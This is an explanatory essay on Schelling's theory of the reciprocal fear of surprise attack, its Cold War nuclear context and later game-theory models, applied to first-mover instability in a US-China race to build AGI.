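# The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack and First-Mover Instability in Races to AGI

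## Surprise attack, second strikes and the race to AGI: the terms needed

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a problem in the theory of conflict in which two sides that would both prefer peace may attack anyway, because each fears that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling named the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the US Air Force. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the chapter's opening example, a householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder means to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on without end.

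The danger depends on the advantage of firing first. If surprise gained nothing, neither man would lose anything by waiting. Because it does gain something, each man's fear of being shot gives him a reason to shoot first, which gives the other man good reason to fear him. Schelling assumed that both sides prefer no fight at all to even a successful surprise attack, so neither has what he called a "fundamental" basis for attack. He saw the same structure between business partners who could each run off with the joint assets, and in a gang whose members might inform on one another before the others silence them. Schelling built a formal model to test the intuition that a small suspicion could feed on itself until somebody fires, and to find out whether this would happen between rational players.

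Schelling was thinking of the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers now ask a similar question about states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Much of their vocabulary comes from the nuclear debate of the late 1950s.

### Why surprise attack worried strategists in 1958

American deterrence then rested mostly on bombers, which spent nearly all their time on the ground, where a surprise Soviet attack might destroy them. In 1954 President Eisenhower asked reporters to imagine Pearl Harbor multiplied, as the historian Benjamin Wilson recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019). The Air Force's main remedy was to get its bombers into the air faster. By October 1957 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was putting up to a third of them on alert, ready to take off within fifteen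 minutes.

Speed was also dangerous, because crews who must take off within minutes of a warning will sometimes take off on a false one. The command therefore adopted a procedure called "fail-safe", under which bombers would fly to a set point and go on to their targets only if they received a special order. When the head of the command explained this to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets, seeing bombers in the air and unsure what they meant, might launch their own weapons. That same month, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described two bomber fleets sighting each other over the Arctic and each concluding that the other side had started a war. He had read press reports that American crews had already taken off in response to meteors and flocks of birds. Schelling wrote his paper between February and April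 of that year, when newspapers were covering a danger similar to the one in his burglary example, although Wilson could not establish what drew him to the subject.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that would still work after an enemy attack. He thought a peacetime count was a poor guide to that number, because one old bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern bombs on the ground. He was answering the many commentators who thought the fear of surprise attack was overdone, since no sane government would start a war when both sides had hydrogen bombs.

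Wohlstetter's best example came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside a bomb's crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale. Few bombers were safely in the air, either. By the Air Force's own figures, each aircraft flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs, though the public widely believed that a third of the bombers were aloft at any moment.

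Survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
- survive the attack,
- receive the decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel,
- get through the air defences, and
- destroy its target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Losses multiply across the hurdles, so a bomber with a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five would have only about a one-in-three chance of clearing them all. Simple remedies also had limits. Scattering the bombers among more bases helped up to a point, but an extra base cost the defender much more than an extra weapon cost the attacker. Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence in the 1960s would be feasible but hard, and that the United States might not have it at critical moments.

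Experts from five Western and five communist states met in Geneva on 10 November 1958 to discuss safeguards against surprise attack, with Wohlstetter among the advisers to the American delegation, according to an editor's note in a 1959 printing of his *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The two sides disagreed even about the purpose of the talks. The American preparatory report, by the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), called them "discussions (not negotiations)". A Moscow radio talk in the files of the CIA (1958) complained that the American delegate called the meeting one of technical experts and would speak only of "reducing" the danger, never of "preventing" it. The Soviets proposed inspection in a zone reaching 800 kilometres to either side of the line that divided Europe, which the Americans judged plainly inadequate. The talks produced no agreement and left the bombers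 as exposed as before. According to a State Department record, William Foster, who had led the American team, denied that the talks had been futile, saying they had yielded some useful intelligence on Soviet military thinking and a better appreciation of what inspection could do.

### First strikes, second strikes and stability

A *first strike* is an attack meant to remove the other side's ability to fight or retaliate before it acts. American officials considered one in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, thought the Pentagon's war plan catastrophic and proposed planning for a limited nuclear strike on the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles. He admitted the risks but hoped a small attack would give the Soviets a reason to spare American cities. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes his target as a "handful"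 of missiles. So within three years of Wohlstetter's warning, the Soviet force was the one that looked exposed to a first strike. President Kennedy knew of the idea, but according to the Archive he was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

A state has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its forces would survive such an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. The standard example of such a force is the missile submarine, which an attacker would have to find before destroying. Wohlstetter expected the first American system, Polaris, to be a very important part of the deterrent, but he warned against treating it as a guarantee because people had recently supposed that land-based missiles were invulnerable too.

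*Preemption* means attacking because you believe the other side is about to attack. The burglar preempts if he fires. Both nuclear powers planned for it, as William Burr showed from declassified histories of the American war plan in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). The American plan in force during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had five main attack options, two of them preemptive, for use on "unequivocal" warning of a coming attack. Former Soviet generals told interviewers that they had feared an American first strike in a crisis, and for years had thought that they too needed a preemptive option. Each side's preemptive option thus gave the other a good reason to have one. Neither side used its option, so the plans are evidence that the fear was mutual, but not that it was enough to start a war.

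In a *preventive attack*, the attacker strikes because it expects the other side to become too strong later, whether or not anyone is about to attack. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, to keep Iraq from eventually acquiring a bomb. Preemption relies on warning of what a rival is about to do, whereas a preventive attack relies on a forecast, often years long, of what a rival will be able to do and will want to do with that ability. A state considering preemption risks being hit if it waits for better evidence. The law generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but generally rejects a preventive one. Governments tend to blur the distinction, and after 2001 the United States used "preemption" for both.

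*First-strike stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that the other may strike. Two states with secure second-strike forces come close to it. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) analysed the American and Soviet arsenals near the end of the Cold War and found no undue instability. It also found that cuts alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the type of weapon and the way each side bases it matter more than the total number. For example, an enemy has more reason to strike first against a small force on a few airfields than against a large force at sea.

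The word "stability" came from Schelling, who had trained as a Keynesian economist and, Wilson argues, borrowed it from models of national income. In those models, a stable system is one that settles down again after a shock. Wilson adds that Wohlstetter and others then applied the word to policies for protecting bombers and missiles that they had worked out years before. This history is a reason to ask which shocks people have in mind when they call a weapon or a treaty "stabilising", though it does not make those earlier policies wrong.

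### AGI and the race between the United States and China

*Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is one way to get there quickly from AGI, in which AI systems help to design better AI systems, which are then better at designing their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that this loop could run through software, chip design and chip manufacturing capacity. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which don't automatically speed up when the thinking does. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Analysts dispute whether AI could give anyone such an advantage, but a rival would have cause for alarm even if it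 only believed that AI could.

In late 2026, the strongest publicly released models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. That gap is a rough estimate, because it covers only released models and because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes and missiles. Washington and Beijing could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead and by how much. Progress is fast. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047; many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. AI agents that write code have become crucial to building the next AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues consider this arguably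 the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

Whether China is racing to superintelligence is disputed. American politicians often speak as if it were. A congressional commission proposed in 2024 that the government fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI, wins. But Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or conduct that looks like an attempt to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors", and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. American behaviour does not fit the story very well either, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip exports to China. However, this case relies on what China does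 in the open, where a secret programme would not show, and by October 2025 some Americans had begun to notice Chinese talk of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also concede that China may feel compelled to race if Americans go on insisting that it already is. The two countries could then end up in a race that neither government wanted. This raises a version of Schelling's question, which is whether fear of a rival's lead, without any wish to dominate, can make two states rush or attack.

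## Schelling's model of two sides that each fear a first strike

The obvious way to model the burglar's predicament is to write down the whole chain of suspicion. Let P₁ be the probability that the burglar would shoot even if he felt safe. P₂ is the probability that he thinks the householder would, P₃ the probability that he thinks the householder thinks he would, and so on. The overall chance that he shoots would then be

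1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

Schelling began with this formula but rejected it because no rule generates the terms. Each one is a new guess, and knowing the first three does not help with the fourth. If every term is 10 per cent, someone who stops after three terms puts the danger at 27 per cent, and someone who continues to ten puts it at 65 per cent, so the answer depends on where they stop. Schelling accepted that one could invent a special game in which roulette wheels decide who has been told what and a formula supplies all the terms, but he doubted that it would tell us much about ordinary cases.

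Schelling therefore gave each player a single number, P, the probability that the player attacks when it should not. He left open whether this would be because of an irrational leader, an accident that sends off the bombers, or the possibility that everyone has misjudged the player and it really does prefer war. He required both players to know both numbers, and to know that the other knows them. Even with this shared knowledge, the players could still frighten themselves further by thinking about P, which is only the initial suspicion.

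### When it pays to hold fire

Schelling set the value of peace at 1 and the value of fighting when both sides attack at once at 0. A side that attacks while the other holds fire gets h, and its victim gets −h. In his main example h is 0.5:

| | Rival attacks | Rival holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **You attack** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **You hold fire** | −0.5 | 1 |

This is an *assurance game*, in which mutual restraint is best for both sides but each holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Schelling assumed that two players will choose peace if both can see that it is the best outcome for each of them. He conceded that this might be too hopeful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

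Now add the risk that the rival attacks anyway. If you attack, you get h when the rival was holding fire, which has probability 1 − P, and 0 when it was attacking too. Your expected payoff is (1 − P)h. If you hold fire, you get 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P, which comes to (1 − P) − Ph. Holding fire is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h, which simplifies to P < 1 − h.

When h, the value of surprise, is 0.5, you do better to hold fire as long as the chance of an attack by the other side is below one half. When h is 0.9, you can tolerate only a 10 per cent chance. Your own probability of attacking by mistake, P, does not appear in the condition, because your decision makes no difference in the cases where you attack by mistake anyway.

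Schelling also gave a version for any four payoffs:

P/(1 − P) < (peace − unilateral attack) / (both attack − being surprised)

The top of the fraction on the right is what a state loses by attacking a rival who would have left it alone. The bottom is what it loses by holding fire against a rival who attacks. In the example both are 0.5, so the limit is even odds. The general version is useful because the payoffs in a real conflict need not be symmetrical, and in a race to AGI they are in dispute. Suppose that peace is worth 1, a successful surprise 0, a simultaneous fight −1 and being surprised −10. The fraction is then 1/9, so a state with nothing to gain from winning does better to attack once the risk of being attacked rises above 10 per cent.

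The risk need not be real, either. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a modern version of the game in which each side may be a "bad type" that always attacks. Their analysis is the same whether the probability that a side is a bad type is the true one or only what the other side believes, for whatever reason, provided that both sides know what the belief is.

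### Why fear does not compound between calculating players

To see what the risk does to the game, Schelling recomputed the payoffs with P built in. Suppose each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking when it has chosen not to. If both choose restraint, peace survives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two ways in which just one side attacks by mistake cancel out, since each side is as likely to be the attacker as the victim, so mutual restraint is worth 0.64. Attacking a rival who has chosen restraint is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The results for three levels of risk are:

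| P for each side | Both choose restraint | Attack a rival who has chosen restraint | What the players choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Both hold fire |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | Both hold fire |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | Both attack |

At 0.8 the game has become a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. An enforceable agreement would be worth only 0.04 to each side.

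Readers of the chapter often miss that at 0.2, the players' fear of each other does not increase the risk of attack. When both values of P are below the limit, neither side chooses to attack and only the original risk remains, but if at least one value is above it, both sides attack for certain. Schelling's householder and burglar can reason in the same way. If each can see that the basic risk is too small to make the other shoot, neither has to fear that the other will shoot out of fear, and the later steps in the chain do not arise.

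Mutual restraint collapses abruptly at the limit. Schelling held one side's P at 0.2 and let its rival's rise from zero. The value of mutual restraint to the first side falls gradually from 0.9 to 0.25, then drops to zero when the rival's P reaches 0.5, because both sides attack. A long peace is weak evidence of a wide margin of safety, because players with a P of 0.45 hold fire just as players at 0.05 do, apart from accidents.

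When an erratic side has a P of 0.8 and a steady side has a P of 0.2, the steady side is the one with a reason to start the war. It expects −0.14 from restraint and 0.1 from attacking, while the erratic side expects 0.46 from restraint and 0.4 from attacking. The erratic side can work out that the steady side will attack, so it attacks as well. Schelling notes that only the larger P matters in such a case. Once it is over the limit, both sides attack whatever the value of the smaller one.

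Schelling checked the result with a second game, in which the players take turns and each turn stands for one more round of "he thinks I think". The number of turns makes no difference if a fixed total risk is spread over them, but a risk that recurs at every turn accumulates. A 5 per cent chance at each turn comes to more than 50 per cent over fourteen turns. A player who foresees all fourteen turns will attack on the first, so the outcome is still all or nothing.

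### The padlock principle

So far every attack on an unsuspecting rival has succeeded. Suppose instead that surprise comes off only with probability Q, and that otherwise the two sides fight on even terms, which is worth 0. Catching a rival who is holding fire is then worth Qh on average. If the same Q applies to both sides, the condition for holding fire becomes

P < 1 − Qh.

When h is 0.5, cutting Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit on P from 0.5 to 0.75. Peace can survive even when both sides would rather win a war than have no war. For example, if h is 1.5 and surprise is certain to work, each side attacks whatever it believes about the other. But if surprise works only half the time, both hold fire as long as P is below 0.25.

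A side can therefore gain by giving up its ability to surprise the other. Schelling works through a case in which your P is 0.2 and your rival's is 0.6. Attacking is worth 0.2 to you and mutual restraint 0.12, so you attack, your rival foresees it, and you both end up with 0. Now suppose that you could not surprise your rival. Attacking would be worth 0 to you and restraint 0.08. Your rival can see that you will hold fire, so you end up with 0.08 instead of 0. This has limits, though. When only one side gives up surprise, the tolerable risk rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and beyond that you would attack anyway, just to avoid being caught by surprise.

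Schelling compares this with two distrustful business partners who each keep a private padlock on the firm's vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. By the same logic, a state might pay for its enemy's alarm system. But a state that gives up its ability to surprise a rival will calm that rival only if the rival can see the change.

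Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND economist, put a similar threshold to practical use. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined a state's "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy strike at which it would be indifferent between waiting and striking first:

critical risk = (no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first)

With Schelling's payoffs, Ellsberg's formula gives one third instead of one half, because it assumes that a first strike always lands before any enemy attack. In Schelling's model, the enemy's attack may already be under way.

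Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American medium-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add little deterrence, because a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, leaving Moscow's expected payoff from striking first almost unchanged. But they would do a great deal of damage in an American first strike, so waiting would become much more dangerous for Moscow. If the Soviet payoff from being struck first falls from −0.5 to −1.5, the Soviet critical risk falls from 33 to 20 per cent. The missiles would also make a first strike more attractive to Washington, and the Soviets would notice this. Ellsberg thought Schelling's reciprocal fear mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low, and this deployment would have lowered both.

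### Nerves, votes and false alarms

Fear does compound when people don't calculate. Suppose the householder and the burglar each become more likely to fire as they grow more frightened. The householder's hand shakes, which makes the burglar nervous, and the burglar's nervousness frightens the householder further. Two equations, each making one man's nervousness depend on the other's, produce the spiral that Schelling had set out to find. But neither man is choosing anything, and Schelling called this form of the theory physiological rather than intellectual. He wanted to know whether a rational player could ever respond to bad news by becoming *somewhat* more likely to attack.

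A group can look from outside like a nervous person even if each of its members is perfectly rational. In a cabinet, for example, members may have different thresholds for voting to attack, and chance may affect who attends the vote. As the danger grows, more members favour attacking, so the probability of a majority rises gradually.

Schelling's main answer was the warning system, because it works even for a single rational leader. Any such system can mistake a bomber for a seagull and let the attack arrive unopposed, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off a "retaliation" against a rival who has done nothing. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but with a given system, demanding less evidence before reacting means missing fewer attacks and acting on more false alarms. People watching for signs of an AI breakthrough would face the same tradeoff.

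In the model, R is the probability that the system catches a real attack, and B is the probability that a false alarm makes its owner attack. B rises with R. If A is the chance of an irrational attack for any other reason, a side's total chance of attacking when it should not is

P = A + B − AB.

P is no longer fixed, because each government partly determines it by choosing how sensitive to make its warning system.

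An invented example shows how a rational government would choose. Suppose h is still 0.5 and the system has two settings. The cautious setting catches 60 per cent of attacks and carries a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, while the jumpy setting catches 90 per cent and carries a 5 per cent chance. If the rival's system is on the cautious setting, then under Schelling's equations the jumpy setting is worthwhile once the chance of a rival attack passes about 17.5 per cent. A government that chooses it accepts five times the risk of attacking by mistake, even though it hasn't decided to attack, and a rival who knows this has more to fear than before.

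If the rival is already on the jumpy setting, the switching point in this example rises to about 20 per cent, because a mistaken attack would be less likely to catch the rival off guard and so would do the attacker more harm. This partly limits how far one side's alertness increases the other's. Schelling noted that the effect could in principle be strong enough to make a government more cautious as its rival became more alert. He also simplified the model by ignoring time. False alarms accumulate every day a system runs, but it can miss an attack only on the day one comes.

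### Reaction curves and the multiplier

These choices can be drawn on a graph, with each side's false-alarm risk on its own axis. One curve shows the risk the first side would choose at each level of the second side's risk, and the other shows the reverse. Where the curves cross, neither side wants to change its choice, given the other's.

Whether the two sides would stay there after a scare depends on the slopes. Suppose each side responds to a one-point increase in the other's risk by raising its own by half a point. Something then pushes the first side's risk up by one point. The second side adds half a point, the first responds with a quarter, the second adds an eighth, and the process dies away. The first side's total increase is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 and so on, which comes to 1.33 points. In general a disturbance is multiplied by

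1 / (1 − product of the two slopes).

When both slopes are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the multiplier is 5.3, so a one-point scare grows into an increase of more than five points. With slopes of 0.99, the multiplier is about 50. If the product reaches 1, each round of alarm is at least as large as the one before, so the crossing point is stable only if the product is below 1.

Because the slopes multiply, one calm side can make up for a jumpy one. If one government responds to each extra point of danger by adding five points, and the other adds only a tenth of a point, the product is 0.5 and the initial scare only doubles.

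Even a stable crossing point is a poor result for both sides. Each government considers the harm that false alarms from its own warning system could do to itself but ignores the harm to its rival, so both make their systems more sensitive than they would if they chose together. Schelling mentions two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, who would both be safer if each were a little less ready to shoot on sight. He shows that in the basic model, if the two sides are alike and must have identical systems, their best agreement is to have no warning system at all. Under those conditions, the winner's gain from a surprise attack and the victim's loss cancel out, so only the chance that nobody attacks matters. This result fails where winning is worth more than peace, because some warning is then needed to make a surprise attack unattractive.

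An agreement to be slower to treat a warning as a real attack would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can examine a radar station, but no outsider can see the instructions on how long to wait before being sure.

### An economist's idea of stability

An economist in 1958 would have recognized the slopes and the multiplier from the simple Keynesian model, in which one person's extra spending becomes another person's income, and that person then spends part of it. If people spend half of every extra dollar, an initial dollar of spending raises national income by two dollars. The Keynesian multiplier is finite as long as people spend less than all of each extra dollar, just as Schelling's is finite as long as the product of the slopes is below 1.

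Schelling had published a textbook on national income models in 1951 and, as Wilson shows, had repeatedly used crossed curves of this kind in his economic papers. In a 1947 paper, he argued that an equilibrium that could not survive disturbances would not last long enough to matter. Wilson also complains that several scholars describe the surprise-attack paper as a study of the prisoner's dilemma, overlooking that Schelling drops the matrix halfway through and turns to a model of continual adjustment.

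In the matrix, "stable" means that neither side has reason to attack at the current level of risk, while in the warning model it means that a scare dies away. Schelling carefully separated the two meanings, but later users of the word often didn't. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, *strategic stability* became a goal of American arms control without ever having an agreed definition.

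The essay also points to a tension in Schelling's own advice. During the Berlin crisis of July 1961, he sent President Kennedy a memo arguing that the purpose of using nuclear weapons there would be to raise the level of risk, and that the targets were incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that each side would answer the other's demonstration with a bigger one until one of them decided to seize the advantage of striking first. In the 1958 model's terms, Schelling was proposing to raise P on purpose and trusting that it would stay below the limit. That could work if both sides knew where the limit was, but governments in a crisis have to guess.

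### What changes when the risks are private

Schelling made both values of P public because he had no better way to stop the chain of guesses about guesses. John Harsanyi found one in the 1960s, when he worked out how to analyse games in which players have private information. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that game theorists developed such methods partly to catch up with Schelling's examples. In models that use these methods, the spiral can occur even between calculating players, which Schelling had ruled out.

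Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two leaders who must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how strong his own reasons against building are, but not how strong the other's are. These reasons may be financial, political or moral. Most possible leaders in the model would prefer that neither side build, but a few have such weak reasons against building that they will build whatever the other side does.

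A made-up example shows how the fear spreads. Suppose being the only side without the weapon means a loss of 10, being the only side with it is worth 0.08, and leaders' costs of building it are spread evenly between 0 and 8. At first, only the 1 per cent of leaders with costs below 0.08 are sure to build. But a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 0.1. Together with the small gain from being ahead, this makes building worthwhile for leaders with costs of up to about 0.18, or 2.2 per cent of them. The chance that the other side builds is now 2.2 per cent, which makes building worthwhile for leaders with costs of up to 0.30, or 3.8 per cent. After a dozen more rounds of this reasoning, everyone builds.

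Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare truly aggressive leaders are, whenever F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c. Here d is the loss from being caught without the weapon, and F(c) is the share of leaders whose costs are at or below c. In Schelling's matrix, nobody attacked until the basic risk reached 50 per cent, but under this condition 1 per cent or even less is enough to cause an arms race.

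The result depends on some leaders having costs at every level in between. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of leaders have costs close to 5. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10 does not justify a cost of 5, so these leaders do not arm and the fear does not spread. Nor does it spread if one side's costs are public knowledge. The spiral therefore requires a good deal of uncertainty on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström think this is realistic, because the appeal of a weapon depends on domestic politics and on the leader's own priorities, which outsiders find hard to read.

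Baliga and Sjöström also find that if the leaders can exchange messages first, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race falls close to zero, provided that aggressive leaders are rare enough. This is surprising because every leader wants the other to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Messages still help because moderately tough leaders care most about matching what the other side does, and sending a hawkish message helps them predict what that will be. Once these leaders have identified themselves, the rest can trust a dovish message enough to hold back, though it will sometimes come from an aggressive leader. However, Baliga and Sjöström warn that talk doesn't help if the problem is a faulty warning system, or if the advantage of striking first is so large that a state would strike a peaceful rival.

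Private information can destroy peace even without aggressive leaders. In *global games*, both sides face the same situation, but each observes it with slightly different noise. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies this idea to surprise attack, separating the temptation to attack a peaceful rival from the fear of being caught by surprise by a hostile one. When both sides know the payoffs exactly, peace can last as long as the temptation is too small to act on. With a little private noise, the gain from staying at peace must also outweigh the loss from being caught by surprise, even if the noise is so slight that the sides almost never misjudge each other.

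Schelling's example falls exactly on that line, because peace is worth 0.5 more than a successful surprise and being surprised is 0.5 worse than fighting on even terms. With no noise and no irrational attackers, Schelling's players keep the peace for any h below 1, but with a little noise they keep it only if h is below 0.5. This second condition means that each side must be willing to refrain from attacking even if it thinks the other is as likely to attack as not.

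More weapons can therefore make a first strike either more or less likely. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that very destructive weapons tend to deter, because they make any war ruinous, while moderately destructive ones may make striking first more urgent. Some inequality in weapons can even help prevent war, since the stronger side has little to fear from a first strike and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. This requires the weaker side to keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

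One side's fear does not always increase the other's, however. In the bargaining model in *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), a more aggressive rival makes a state more aggressive too when conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the state backs down as its rival becomes more threatening, as in the game of chicken, and Schelling's curves would slope the other way.

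According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, an influential model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd implies that such spirals between two peaceful states should make up only a small share of conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. But in Kydd's model the two sides meet only once. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, they meet repeatedly, and each may occasionally mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one without the other finding out. The mistaken side retaliates, and the other side sees an unprovoked attack. Even when such errors are very rare, one can start a long conflict, and in some versions of the model a permanent one. Their contemporary example is Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo and China took as a serious escalation.

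## What striking first means in a race to AGI

Schelling's householder can strike first only by firing, but a state in a race to AGI can do so in at least three ways. It can rush to build or deploy AGI before its rival, attack the rival's AI programme, or use an established lead against the rival. These moves differ in how much surprise helps, how long they take and whether the other side can undo them, though writers on AI often treat them as a single move.

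| | Does surprise matter? | How long does it take? | Can the rival undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rushing to build or deploy** | Somewhat, because secrecy delays the rival's response | Months or years | Yes, until the lead becomes decisive |
| **Attacking a rival's programme** | Yes, because a warned rival can protect its sites | Minutes to weeks | It can often rebuild, but a war may have begun |
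| **Using a finished lead** | Greatly, if the victim could still retaliate | Hours for a weapon, years for economic growth | No, if the lead is decisive |

A rush usually leaves the rival time to respond. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that today's methods require data centres too large to hide, and that a rival could also catch up cheaply by stealing the trained model. In that respect, rushing is more like mobilising an army than firing a gun. Near the end of a race, the rival might have less time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. A rival might then see the rush and still be unable to respond to it.

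An attack on a programme could be much quicker. Katzke and Futerman mention cyber, conventional and even tactical nuclear attacks on data centres and chip factories. Heavy security might make a project easier to destroy, because gathering everything in one guarded place exposes it to a single attack. If the victim can rebuild, the attacker gains only time, but it can't undo an act of war against a nuclear power.

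Using a lead in AI after winning it comes closest to what Schelling had in mind. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, those who expect AI to be decisive anticipate new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. But a state might also use its lead slowly. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers both a sudden "wonder weapon" and a surge in science and industry that shifts the international distribution of power. Economic growth does not depend on surprise, and the rival may be unable to identify a day when an attack began.

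A state that rushes may have no plan to use its lead against anyone. Its rival can see the data centres but has to guess the state's intentions.

### The race in Schelling's matrix

We can put this guess into Schelling's matrix by letting "attack" mean rushing for a decisive lead and P be the chance that the rival is moving to seize one. Mutual restraint is still worth 1, winning alone is worth 0.5, and a race in which both rush is worth 0. If being left behind is worth −0.5, the payoffs are the same as in the burglar example, and a state does better to hold back if P is below 0.5.

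Many people expect being left behind to be far worse than that. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank paper that collects arguments on both sides, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. That would mean either that the Communist Party had lost power or that China was no longer a great power. Suppose, then, that being left behind costs −10. Schelling's formula now puts the limit on P at about 0.048:

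| Winning alone | Being left behind | Holding back is better if P is below | Why a state rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Fear |
| 0.5 | −10 | 0.048 | Fear |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | No value of P | Gain |

A limit of 0.048 would require a government to be more than 95 per cent sure that its rival was not making a bid for dominance. Satellites can help it estimate a data centre's capacity, but the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms are running inside.

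However, the limit also depends on how bad a mutual race would be. If rushing together carries a serious risk that both sides lose control of what they build, a race is worth less than 0. If it is worth −5, the limit on P rises from 4.8 to about 9 per cent. If it is worth −10, racing is as bad as being left behind, so a state gains nothing by joining a race and does better to hold back at any P below 100 per cent. The limit would also rise if a state could spot a rush early enough to catch up, since the loss from being left behind for a few months might be much smaller than 10.

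Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, on the grounds that the race itself is dangerous. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, rushing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect. But their example makes being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, which someone who favours racing would dispute. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, likewise find that the type of game depends on the size of the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control.

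### Fear, gain and the "Jackpot Jinx"

When winning alone is worth 1.5, restraint fails even if P is zero. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and the motive is gain instead of fear. A state that knew for certain its rival was holding back would also hold back if it were acting out of fear, but would go ahead if it wanted the prize. Inspections can therefore help when the motive is fear, but not when it is gain.

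*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives an example of the second situation. Two gunslingers would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings help in many prisoner's dilemmas because each player can punish the other's cheating next time, but here the player who gets cheated may be dead. A state whose rival has gained a decisive strategic advantage would have the same difficulty. Fearon thinks that two states in a pure assurance game, by contrast, should be able to avoid fighting by communicating.

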